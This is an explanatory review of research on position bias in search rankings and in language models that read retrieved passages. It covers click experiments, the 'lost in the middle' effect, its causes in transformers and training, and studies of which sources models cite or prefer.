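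Examination has no exact counterpart when a language model receives the whole list as text. The model doesn't have to scroll, but it may still use some parts of a long text less than others.

### Randomised rankings on commercial sites

Search engines and shopping sites can run reordering tests on their ordinary users. Showing everyone a random list would give unbiased data but poor results, so *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) proposes a way to learn from small changes to the order. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the way results are presented does not bias the resulting relevance judgements. For instance, a site could swap two neighbouring results for a random half of its users, few of whom would see a noticeably worse list.

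The travel site Expedia ranked hotels at random in about 30% of the searches in a dataset from 2012 and 2013. Greminger (2021), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analysed 51,510 of these randomised searches, which showed an average of about 26 hotels each. Because the order was random, hotels in first position were no better on average than those in tenth, so any difference in their click rates beyond chance came from position.

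The sample has more than 50,000 lists, which is enough to detect small effects. People clicked about 4% of the hotels shown, and the margin of error on the click rate for a top position is a few tenths of a percentage point. But every search in the sample includes at least one click, so the data can't be used to test whether a bad order made people leave without clicking.

Greminger also measured whether position helps some hotels more than others, using the formula

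*P*(click) = *x*β − *k*(γ + *x*θ) + τ

Here *k* is the hotel's position, *x* stands for its price, star rating and other attributes, and τ is a separate term for each search. Moving a hotel up one place lowers *k* by 1, which raises the chance of a click by γ + *x*θ. With invented numbers, the gain might be 0.3 percentage points for a hotel at $170 and 0.4 for an otherwise identical one at $70. A second version of the formula predicts bookings instead of clicks.

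Cheaper hotels and hotels that were more attractive overall gained more clicks and bookings from moving up. The simple click model predicts a larger gain for attractive hotels, because being seen more often helps a hotel most when people like it. Because the gains differ, it would be wrong to assume the same position effect for every hotel on the list.

Even a random ranking doesn't reproduce ordinary searching exactly, because it also changes which other hotels are listed around each one. Those surrounding results can affect what people choose. The Cornell students chose less relevant pages when the list as a whole was worse.

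Keane and colleagues warn that a search engine that learns from clicks without accounting for position may promote a page because people clicked it when it was at the top, which then brings it more clicks. An initially popular page could stay first even if it isn't the best.

### From clicks to opinions

The order of results may also affect what people believe. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on whether search rankings biased towards a political candidate can shift voting preferences. They called this shift the search engine manipulation effect. According to a summary of research on the effect in *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), prominent viewpoints can change people's attitudes, often without their noticing, particularly when they had no strong opinion beforehand.

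Reordering search results can shift people's opinions even if they don't trust the search engine. If articles favouring one candidate fill the top of the list, someone who opens only the first three will read one side of the argument and may be persuaded by it. To find out whether rank itself persuades people, an experimenter could have everyone read the same articles in the same order and vary only the rank displayed beside each one. A preference stated after a single search session is also weak evidence of how someone will vote, because voters have weeks to hear from other sources and change their minds.

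## Experiments that move one passage through a fixed set

Researchers test whether language models use some parts of a list of results better than others by giving a model a question and a fixed set of passages, exactly one of which contains the answer. They move the answer passage to different positions, keep the other passages, called distractors, in the same order, and count how often the model answers correctly for each position.

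Suppose the dog owner asks how long the Marlow 3 takes to charge. The search returns 20 passages, and only the hobbyist's blog gives the answer, four hours. An experimenter puts the blog first, then fifth, then tenth, and so on. If the model replies "four hours" in 76% of runs when the blog comes first and 54% when it comes tenth, the blog's position has affected how often the model finds the answer.

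### Lost in the middle

Those percentages are close to the real ones for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the best-known experiment of this kind, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. For distractors, they used the passages that a retrieval system rated most relevant to the question among those without the answer. The question came after the passages. With 20 passages, the models answered correctly this often:

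| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the answer was at the start (primacy), next best when it was at the end (recency) and worst when it was in between. This U-shaped pattern is named "lost in the middle" after the paper. The other models followed it less closely. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points, and LongChat-13B mostly showed only primacy.

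Longer lists reduce accuracy most when the answer is in the middle. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that accepts longer texts scored 77% with the answer first among 10 passages and 73% with it first among 30. Its lowest score across positions fell from 61% to about 51%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages, more than it did with the answer in tenth position. The prompt may partly explain this, rather than harm from the passages themselves. It told the model to use only the search results, so a model that overlooked the right passage was not supposed to answer from memory either. The other three models always did better with the passages than without them.

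The U-shape didn't hold consistently in much longer texts. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), found that models generally did best when the answer was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. *MMLongBench* (2025) ran a similar test on models that also read images. At 128,000 tokens, some favoured only the beginning and others only the end.

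### Smaller gaps in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-passage test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* with eight newer models and 500 questions each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. They placed the answer in the same five positions. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst position.

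| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
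| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still had a U-shape, but a gap of two or three points is much smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22. Li and colleagues conclude that position effects shrink as models grow. However, most of that improvement comes between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. The average barely changes from there up to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

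Some of the remaining gaps may be noise. Even if position has no effect, the best of five scores will be higher than the worst unless all five are identical. If 10% of a model's results changed between any two positions for reasons unrelated to position, a test with 500 questions would show a gap of about 2.3 points on average. GPT-5.2's results are consistent with no position effect.

The test may also understate the effect, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, so most were probably easy to rule out. Real search results are usually at least loosely related to the question. Liu, Lin and colleagues had also tried random distractors, and accuracy rose but still varied with position.

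The other reason is that a large model may already know the answer. If it knows the answer with probability *m*, and otherwise finds it at position *k* with probability *u*ₖ, then

accuracy at position *k* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*ₖ

If *u*ₖ is 0.9 at the start and 0.6 in the middle, a model that knows 20% of the answers from memory scores 92% and 68%, a gap of 24 points. A model that knows 90% of them scores 99% and 96%, although it overlooks the middle passage just as often. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that Llama 3.3 70B answered 92% of the questions in one trivia dataset without any passages. The smaller models they tested showed stronger position effects on questions about obscure subjects, where memory helped less. An AI search system gets many questions that its model can't answer from memory, such as those about this week's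 prices, so a flat curve on Wikipedia questions may understate how much position matters in AI search.

Extended reasoning also seems to help. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 gave flatter curves when they reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting passages, and in 28% it did not pick out the most relevant passage. The remaining cases had no clear explanation.

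### An advantage for the first passage only

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Lost at the End*, where they ran the test on questions about pictures. For example, a model sees a photograph of a railway station and has to say who operates it, using ten Wikipedia passages. The researchers put the answer passage first, fifth or tenth and kept everything else identical. The other passages came from the top 50 results of a strong retrieval system, so they were often about something similar.

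Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 45.2% of questions in one dataset with the answer passage first, 32.3% with it fifth and 28.6% with it last. Across three models and two datasets, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher with the passage first than with it last. Accuracy rose again at the end in only one of the six combinations. The gap did not shrink when the researchers removed the pictures from three of the combinations, which suggests that it comes from how the models handle text.

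The same three models also favoured the first position over the last on 500 of the text questions from the 2023 experiment, but the gap was only 5 to 7 points, much smaller than on pictures. Larger models showed the effect too. On one picture dataset, the gap was 14.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 16.5 for the 7-billion one and 10.5 for a 32-billion one.

Wrong answers also varied with position. When the answer passage came last, more than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors repeated something from a distractor. For example, when asked who operates Dresden's main station, the model named the operator of Munich's underground, which it had taken from a passage about Munich. The retrieval system had ranked that passage highest among the distractors, so the model may have chosen it because of its position or because it resembled the question.

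To separate the effect of position from that of similarity, the researchers reversed the order of the distractors. The model then took its wrong answer from the least similar distractor, now first, 73 times, and from the most similar, now ninth, 7 times.

*Who is in the Spotlight* (2025), another study using pictures, reached a different conclusion. It reports a consistent U-shape for GPT-4o and three open models on text, charts and mixtures of the two, but its results are less uniform than that. With three charts, GPT-4o scored 73% when the right one was first, 71% when it was second and 81% when it was last. Llama-3.2-11B's scores fell steadily as the right item moved from first to last, both on charts and on mixed material. The two papers used different models and tasks, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which changes the shape. It would be unwise to assume that a new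 system has either pattern without testing it.

### When the list contains real search results

In these experiments, exactly one passage contains the answer. A real list of search results might have several such passages or none, and it might also include passages that convincingly suggest a wrong answer. Cuconasu and colleagues studied how position affects both useful and misleading passages.

They measured how misleading a passage is by showing it to a model on its own. The model had to answer the question from the passage or reply that it contained no answer. The "distracting effect" of an irrelevant passage is

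DE = 1 − *P*(the model declines to answer)

A passage about the battery life of the Marlow 2 might score near 1 for a question about the Marlow 3, while one about the history of vacuum cleaners would score near 0. The researchers call passages that score above 0.8 hard distractors and those that score below 0.2 weak distractors.

In a controlled test with five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the following percentages of correct answers:

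| Position of the answer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard distractor in 3rd position | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Hard distractor in 5th position | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Moving the passage with the answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points when all the distractors were weak. A single hard distractor lowered accuracy on average by about 6 points when placed third and about 7 when placed fifth. Hard distractors misled the model more at the start and end of the list than in the middle. The passage with the answer was also more effective at the start and end.

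Someone who knew which passage held the answer and which was the hard distractor could use this effect to raise accuracy. The model scored 76.7% with the answer last and the hard distractor third, and 71.6% with the two exchanged. But a search engine ranks both highly because both look relevant. Better retrieval found more of the right passages but also more hard distractors. At least one hard distractor appeared in the top ten for 51% of questions with an older keyword method, 63% with a modern system that matches passages by meaning, and 66% when a second model re-sorted the modern system's results.

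Cuconasu and colleagues then gave four models the top five results for 1,500 questions in five orders: the search order, its reverse, a random order, and two orders designed around each model's favoured positions. One of these two aimed to put likely answers where the model used them best, and the other aimed to put likely distractors where they did least harm. None of the other four orders differed significantly from the random order. The reported comparisons with ten results included one exception. Qwen 2.5 7B, using the modern retrieval system without re-sorting, scored 71.0% with likely answers in its favoured positions and 68.9% with a random order.

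The paper concludes that position has a minimal impact in realistic conditions, but its results suggest that the usual search order does slightly worse than random order. With re-sorted results, search order scored lower in all eight comparisons (four models at two list lengths), by 1.1 points on average. The comparisons aren't independent, since the models answered the same questions, and no single difference was significant. Still, a small disadvantage would not be surprising, because the question came after the passages and search order put the best-ranked passage furthest from it.

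The results also do not establish that opposing effects cancelled out. The effect was small even in the controlled setting, so reordering could improve results only slightly. Several of the top results often contained the answer, so at least one was likely to be in a good position whatever the order. To test the paper's explanation, an experimenter could remove the hard distractors from the real lists and see whether order began to matter.

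### Masks and distance

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from others. In most of them, a causal mask restricts attention to earlier tokens, so a passage in tenth position can draw on the nine before it but not on any after it.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically why this favours early text. A transformer applies attention in many layers, each working on the output of the one before. After the first layer, later tokens already contain information from earlier ones, so drawing on a later token also brings in the earlier ones again.

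Three words are enough to show the effect. Assume that each word draws equally on itself and every earlier word. After one layer, the third word contains a third of each word. In the second layer, it takes a third of the first word, which is still unmixed, a third of the second, which is now half first word, and a third of itself. The first word's share is then

⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 11/18, or about 61%

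| Contents of the third word | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| After two layers, keeping half of the old content each time | 32% | 24% | 44% |

With enough layers, almost everything would come from the first word. Real transformers don't behave this way, partly because each layer adds its result to the token's existing content instead of replacing it. The last row of the table includes a simple version of this addition. In that row, the first and last words have larger shares than the middle word, so even a three-word example can produce a U-shape.

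In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) analyse this mixing of old and new content together with the mask and the way a model represents position. They find that the three shift influence in different directions and often produce a U-shape. Unlike earlier theory, their analysis does not predict that influence in a very deep model must always collapse onto the start of the text.

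Recency is usually explained by the way a model represents position. Attention alone does not register word order, so engineers add position encodings, many of which weaken the connection between tokens as they get farther apart. When the question comes after the passages, the last passage is closest to it. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes the U-shape as a competition between primacy from the mask and recency from this decay. According to MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), stronger links between nearby words can reduce the bias towards the beginning, but extra layers weaken this effect.

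Measurements of attention partly fit this account. *Found in the Middle* (2024) reported that Vicuna-7B, an open model, gave more attention to the first and last documents whatever they contained. The model's responses also relied heavily on the first document, even after the researchers shuffled the documents.

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, which has no causal mask on its input, so every part of the input can draw on every other part. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position as long as the input was no longer than the texts it had trained on. The U-shape returned with longer inputs, so removing the mask doesn't fully eliminate the effect of position.

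They also tried putting the question both before and after the passages, so that a model with a causal mask could use the question while processing them. This made little difference to the curves. If the mask did harm mainly by preventing that use, the change should have helped more.

### What models learn from their training data

Architecture can't account for all the differences between models. In the 2023 experiment, the smallest Llama 2 model showed a bias only toward the end, while the two larger ones showed a bias toward both the start and the end. More layers might explain the added bias toward the start, but the larger models could also have learned to use early text that the smallest one could not.

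Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested the influence of training directly in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. The models never saw ordinary text, so the researchers controlled exactly which parts of each list the models needed to remember.

In one task, free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. Every noun was equally important, yet the models tended to begin with the first noun and work forwards. In the other task, running span, the model had to repeat only the last one to seven nouns. The last noun was therefore always needed, while the seventh from the end was needed only occasionally, and the models remembered nouns better the closer they were to the end. When the researchers trained the GPT-2 models on both tasks together, recall of the full list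 became U-shaped. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end of the list.

The recency effect is unsurprising, since the task rewarded it. The primacy effect is more interesting, because free recall treated every noun as equally important. But this effect concerned where the models started their recall. They recalled almost the whole list, so this task alone did not make them forget the middle.

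To see where the primacy came from, the researchers trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, also favoured the beginning. T5, which processes the whole list in both directions, was equally likely to start anywhere. Primacy therefore seems to depend on both a model that processes text in order and a task that requires the whole list.

They also disabled the layers that showed a strong "attention sink", a tendency to attend heavily to the first token regardless of its content. This removed the primacy effect and impaired free recall, but had no significant effect on running span. But disabling whole layers could also remove other functions. In AI search, the first token of the prompt usually belongs to the instructions, so a sink there would not necessarily favour the first search result.

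These experiments show that training can produce each part of the U-shape, but not that it did so in commercial models, whose training data is far more varied. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) provides more evidence that training matters, but it studies models that find passages rather than those that write answers. Position here means where the answer appears inside a passage. One model trained on answers at the beginning scored 0.78 out of 1 when the answer was at the beginning and 0.41 when it was at the end. Training on answers in the middle moved the highest score to the middle, and training on all positions equally made the scores nearly the same across positions.

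### Trust in rank or uneven reading

All of these causes could favour the first result without the model treating it as more reliable. A causal mask, for example, would favour early text in a novel as much as in a list of search results. But a model may also learn to treat the first result as more reliable if its training data often lists the most useful search result first.

The preference for the last passages suggests that trust in rank is not the whole explanation. A reader who trusted a search engine would favour the top results and have no reason to prefer the twentieth to the tenth. Liu, Lin and colleagues also found U-shaped accuracy curves when models had to look up a value in a list of random strings, which was not ranked by relevance. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst on this task with items in the middle, although Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect.

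They also tested more directly whether the models relied on rank. They shuffled the distractors and told the models, "The search results are ordered randomly." The U-shape remained. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer was first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, as one would expect if the models had relied a little on rank and stopped when told the order was random. But shuffling the distractors could also have caused this small shift.

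The evidence from *Lost at the End* is harder to interpret. The model strongly preferred the first passage, and in most cases the preference did not recover at the end. Trust in rank would produce this pattern. Reversing the distractors put the least similar passage first, but the model had no indication of this. It may have relied on that passage because the best result usually comes first, or because it made better use of text in that position. The reversal therefore rules out similarity as the main reason for the preference, but not trust in rank.

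Uneven reading is the better-supported explanation for the U-shape in text, though trust in rank may contribute slightly. Both explanations remain possible for the models that strongly favour the first passage. Repeating the test while telling those models that the order is random would help distinguish between the two.

### Finding an answer and choosing a source

All these tests score whether the answer is correct, not which source the model cites. This works when only one passage contains the answer, because a model that answers correctly must have used that passage or learned the answer in training. A position effect in these tests means that the model sometimes misses information in its input. It doesn't show which source the model would cite if several contained the answer.

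All three reviews of the Marlow 3 give its battery life, so a model that always cited whichever came first would answer correctly in every order. An accuracy test would show no position effect, even though position decided every citation. Conversely, a model might often miss the blog's charging time when the blog is in tenth position, yet choose between three short reviews based only on their text.

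The same limitation applies to the real search results that Cuconasu and colleagues reordered. If three of five passages contain the answer, a new order may leave accuracy unchanged even though the model switches from one passage to another. Their finding that order hardly affects accuracy is reassuring for someone who wants a correct answer, but a publisher can't use it to determine which source gets the link.

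*Lost at the End* includes one test with two passages that both contained the answer. Liu, Gu and colleagues found 240 questions for which the retrieval system had returned such a pair, nearly always different parts of the same Wikipedia article. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 50.8% of the questions correctly with one passage in first position. Its accuracy was 53.8% when the other passage was added in tenth position, a difference that could be due to chance. When the one in first position was placed fifth instead, adding the other in tenth significantly raised accuracy, from 37.5% to 41.7%.

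A second copy of the answer at the end of the list added little when the first passage already contained it. This suggests that the model relied mainly on the first passage, but the model wasn't required to cite a source, and in most cases the correct answer could have come from either passage. To measure a preference between adequate sources, an experimenter has to record which one the model cites and then swap their positions.

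## Experiments that swap the order of two competing sources

Vishwakarma and colleagues, who work at the marketing-software company Sprinklr, swapped the order of two competing sources in nearly all of their 252,000 trials with six models. They wanted to know which features of a page get it cited, so that companies could improve their pages.

### Reviews that differ in one feature

The researchers used GPT-4o to collect 100 product reviews and replace all brand, product and publisher names with invented ones. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of versions that differed in one of 18 features. In one pair, a vacuum cleaner "delivers exceptional cleaning" in one version and "might possibly deliver cleaning" in the other. Apart from the feature being tested, both versions contained the same facts, and their lengths were within 5% of each other. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,440 pairs and found no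 unintended differences.

Each feature was tested with 80 pairs of texts and three wordings of the question. Each combination was run five times in each of the two orders, which makes 2,400 trials per feature for each model. The model received the question, then two results in the format of a web search, and wrote an answer with links. The outcome was which of the two addresses came first in the answer.

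The table gives odds ratios for some of the features, calculated with the logit formula for a two-order swap. Each is the odds that the version named first in the row gets the first citation, adjusted for position. A value of 1 means no preference.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic or off topic | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 221 | >10,000 | >10,000 |
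| Price or no price | >10,000 | >10,000 | 36.1 | 7.82 | 6.26 | 30.4 |
| Recent date or old date | >10,000 | >10,000 | 68.7 | 14.4 | 1,494 | >10,000 |
| Recent date or no date | 1.99 | 13.0 | 3.67 | 1.15 | 3.53 | 1.99 |
| No date or old date | 2.32 | 2.28 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Clear sections or dense paragraphs | 1.68 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| First or second position | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 2,002 | 1,795 | >10,000 |

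(The description of the method lists GPT-5-Nano where the results list GPT-5, so it isn't clear which of the two the fourth column describes.)

Vishwakarma and colleagues call topic, price, date and position "gatekeepers" and say each has an odds ratio above 100 in all six models. Their results support this only for topic and position. The odds ratio is below 100 in four models for price and in two models for a recent date over an old one. Formatting made little difference.

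A date does not seem to add a fixed amount to a page's appeal. If it did, the odds ratio for a recent date over an old one would be roughly the product of the odds ratios from the other two date comparisons, but it is much larger in all six models. For GPT-5.2, the product is 1.99 × 1.48, or about 3, while the measured value is above 10,000. Perhaps an old date counts against a page mainly when a newer page is beside it. The three tests also used different random selections of reviews, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, a page's advantage over one rival doesn't show how it would do against another.

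### Reading the very large odds ratios

Vishwakarma and colleagues treat odds ratios above 10,000 only as signs of a decisive win, because estimates that large are imprecise. When one version wins every trial, the best-fitting estimate is infinite, and when it wins nearly every trial, a few results can change the estimate enormously.

The values also describe a typical pair of texts rather than all trials together, because the full formula includes an adjustment for each pair. If pairs differ greatly, the overall share of wins is less extreme than the odds ratio implies. At odds of 10,000 to 1, the favoured version wins 99.99% of trials for a typical pair, but it would win only about 96% of all trials if the pairs varied with a standard deviation of 5 on the logit scale. The paper doesn't give the plain percentages, which would be easier to interpret.

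The fitting software issued warnings for 17 of the 108 estimates. Thirteen were for a degenerate Hessian, which means the software could not compute reliable margins of error. The other four were for singular fits, in which the software estimated some of the variation between pairs or orders as zero. Gemini's odds ratio for position and GPT-5's for topic both have warnings, but these matter less because the results are so one-sided. Warnings matter more for moderate results, such as the six estimates for including comparisons with other products. Three of those have warnings, and their values range only from 1.78 to 7.45.

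### When position decides

In the position test, unlike the other 17, the researchers didn't swap the order of the two versions, because order was the feature being tested. Version A always came first. They don't state what the two texts were, but their general rule that the versions in a pair differ in only one feature suggests that the texts were identical or nearly identical.

The result is almost purely a position effect if the texts were identical, but if they were two paraphrases, part of A's advantage could come from its wording. Wording seems unlikely to explain odds of 1,795 to 1 or more, since the better paraphrase would have had to come first in nearly all 80 pairs. Still, another 1,200 trials per model with the order reversed would have settled the question.

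The topic test shows that the advantage of coming first has limits. The on-topic version won almost always, even though the off-topic version, which discussed unrelated products, came first in half the trials. The on-topic version must therefore usually have won from second position too. If position alone had decided the winner, the two versions would have won equally often, and the odds ratio would have been 1.

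So position appears to decide between sources that are nearly equal, but it doesn't make up for failing to address the question. A thin but relevant review placed above a thorough one would be a harder test than an off-topic page. The researchers compared deep with shallow coverage, and the odds ratio for the deeper review ranged from 3.98 for GPT-5.2 to more than 10,000 for Claude. The paper doesn't report the strength of the position effect for any of the 17 content tests, so it's unclear whether a shallow review could still win from first position.

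That omission also makes the moderate odds ratios hard to use. GPT-5 Mini's odds ratio for including a price is 6.26. With no position effect, the version with the price would win 86% of the time. If position mattered as much as it did in the position test, where the odds were 1,795 to 1, the odds for that version would be about 11,200 to 1 in first position and 1 to 287 in second. It would then win almost exactly half the trials across both orders. A study that always put it first would have concluded that including a price guarantees a citation, while a study that always put it second would have concluded that companies should remove their prices.

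The weak results for formatting have the same problem. A strong position effect can hide a slight preference for clear sections, as it hid preferences between colours in *Fragile Preferences*. The advice that formatting doesn't matter may therefore be right only in that formatting rarely outweighs position.

The study also counted only the first address in each answer. About 86% of answers contained one address, and 10.5% contained two or more. If a model cited both reviews in the order it read them, the study would count a win for the first position, even though both publishers got a link. If such answers were more common when the texts were nearly identical, the position test overstates how much position affects whether a page is cited at all.

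Using two sources made it possible to trace each result to one feature, but a real search often returns ten. A list of two has no middle, so the study can't show whether middle sources do worse than the last one. The study also put the question before the sources, which could weaken any advantage of being last. In *Lost in the Middle*, the question came after the sources.

### When the sources contradict each other

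The paired reviews mostly agreed, so the model could cite either without giving a wrong answer. When two sources disagree, the model has to choose between them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this choice with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The experiment used pairs of tables about invented people, organisations, buildings and other things. In one pair, a civil registry gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987, and a social media user gives it as 15 October 1986. The tables are otherwise identical. The model has to choose date A or date B, and because Sarah Kim doesn't exist, it can't rely on memory. The experiment included 7,440 such pairs and showed each in both orders.

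The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, first without source names and then with them. They measured source preference as the change in that probability. If a model gives the first date a probability of 60% without names and 75% when the registry's name is on it, the measured preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The result held when the researchers replaced the letters A and B with numbers, and when they added a "can't be answered" option and tested all six orders of the three options.

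Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, with a correlation of −0.4 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). Schuster and colleagues conclude that their estimates are conservative, since position bias may hide part of a model's preference for a source. Suppose, for example, that naming the registry triples the odds that each of two models chooses the registry's date. When no sources are named, one model has no position bias and gives each date 50%, while the other gives the first date 90%.

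| | No position bias | Strong bias towards the first date |
|---|---|---|
| Registry's date first | 50% → 75% | 90% → 96% |
| Registry's date second | 50% → 75% | 10% → 25% |
| Average gain for the registry | 25 points | 11 points |

The name has the same effect on the odds in both models, but the measured preference is less than half as large in the model with position bias. The name can add only a few percentage points to a date that already has 90%.

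But the correlation is weak evidence. If position bias and source preference were unrelated, 13 models would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 18% of the time. Model size could also explain the correlation. Khan and colleagues found weaker source preferences in small models, and if small models are also more sensitive to position, the correlation would appear even if position bias didn't hide source preferences.

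Llama-3.1-70B had a strong position bias but still showed source preferences. A model that ignored the names and always chose the same position would have scored zero, so the names must have changed its probabilities. Schuster and colleagues describe this as source preference overcoming position bias, which may overstate the result, because the measure counts every change in probability, whether or not the model's answer changes. In the example above, the registry gains 15 points, but when its date is second, the biased model still gives the first date 75% and chooses it.

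The position bias could also come partly from the letters, since the first table's date was always answer A in the main test.

Repetition had a larger effect than the source names. When the same social media user's table appeared twice against one table from a government agency, all 13 models switched to preferring the user's version. The researchers showed the models the tables in every order, so position alone doesn't explain the switch. Naming two users above a single table didn't reverse the preference, which suggests that the repeated text mattered more than the number of supporters. In search results, several sites that copied the same press release might gain an advantage that no reordering would remove.

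These results come from multiple-choice questions, where the models didn't write prose or attach links. A model that adopts the registry's date in a written answer might still cite both sources and explain that they disagree.

### Real publishers and shops

A model can't draw on a publisher's reputation when the sources are invented, but that reputation is often what matters to users. Khan and colleagues put the names of real news outlets, academic journals and online shops on matched items and asked 12 models to choose the better one.

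The match was closest for products, where both listings had the same description and price. For research papers, the models compared two paraphrases of the same abstract. The news stories were less alike. A version of GPT-4o wrote both from a brief topic, such as rain cutting a concert short, and kept trying until their headlines and text differed. The stories could therefore differ in detail and quality, and these differences cancel out only if each outlet's name appears equally often on both stories.

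Models chose Best Buy's listing 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Khan and colleagues report controlling for order, so a model that always chose the first listing should have picked each shop about half the time. The 97% rate therefore suggests that the shop's name nearly always outweighed position for electronics. In the Sprinklr study, position decided almost every choice between texts that were probably identical except for their invented names. A familiar name may decide such choices instead of position, but the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

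The models' preferences for academic journals also depended on the subject, as a sensible reader's might. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

The form of the name can also matter. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its ordinary name but only 53% under its X handle. Its website address didn't produce the same drop, so hiding the name but not the address may do little to conceal the source.

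Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a reliable substitute for these tests. Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often differed from the choices they made between items. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with choices in 195 cases and found significant preferences in opposite directions in 38.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model acted as a news editor and chose one of three articles based on journalistic standards. The researchers balanced all possible orders of the three viewpoints. They ran the test with outlet names hidden, with names shown, with an instruction not to favour any source, and with names swapped between pairs of viewpoints.

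Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Models still chose those outlets' names when they were attached to right-leaning articles. The smaller models had weaker preferences. Telling a model not to be biased did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

### Citations to left- and right-leaning news

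In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) also used AllSides, but they had five models answer questions and cite their sources instead of choosing an article to publish. Each of the 1,340 questions came with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about the same event. Human reviewers judged the two articles equally relevant for 94% of a sample of 50 questions, so the articles were similar enough that their order could affect which one a model cited.

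The researchers controlled for order by running each pair both ways. They also told the models that the order was random and not to favour a document for its position. Telling them this could reduce their trust in rank, but the study can't show whether it did, because every model was told this in every condition.

Their index of political preference is

(*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *R*) × 100%

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The highest score was 10.64%, for Qwen2.5-14B. The paper interprets this as being 10.64% more likely to cite left-leaning news, but it means a split of 55.3% to 44.7%, or about 24% more citations for the left.

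The table restates the results as the share of citations that went to the left-leaning article. The last two columns split its advantage over 50% into a part due to the text and a part due to the outlet's name, assuming that the two add up.

| Model | Own names | Names removed | Names swapped | Advantage from text | Advantage from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.4% | 51.0% | 49.6% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
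| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 52.6% | 51.4% | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |
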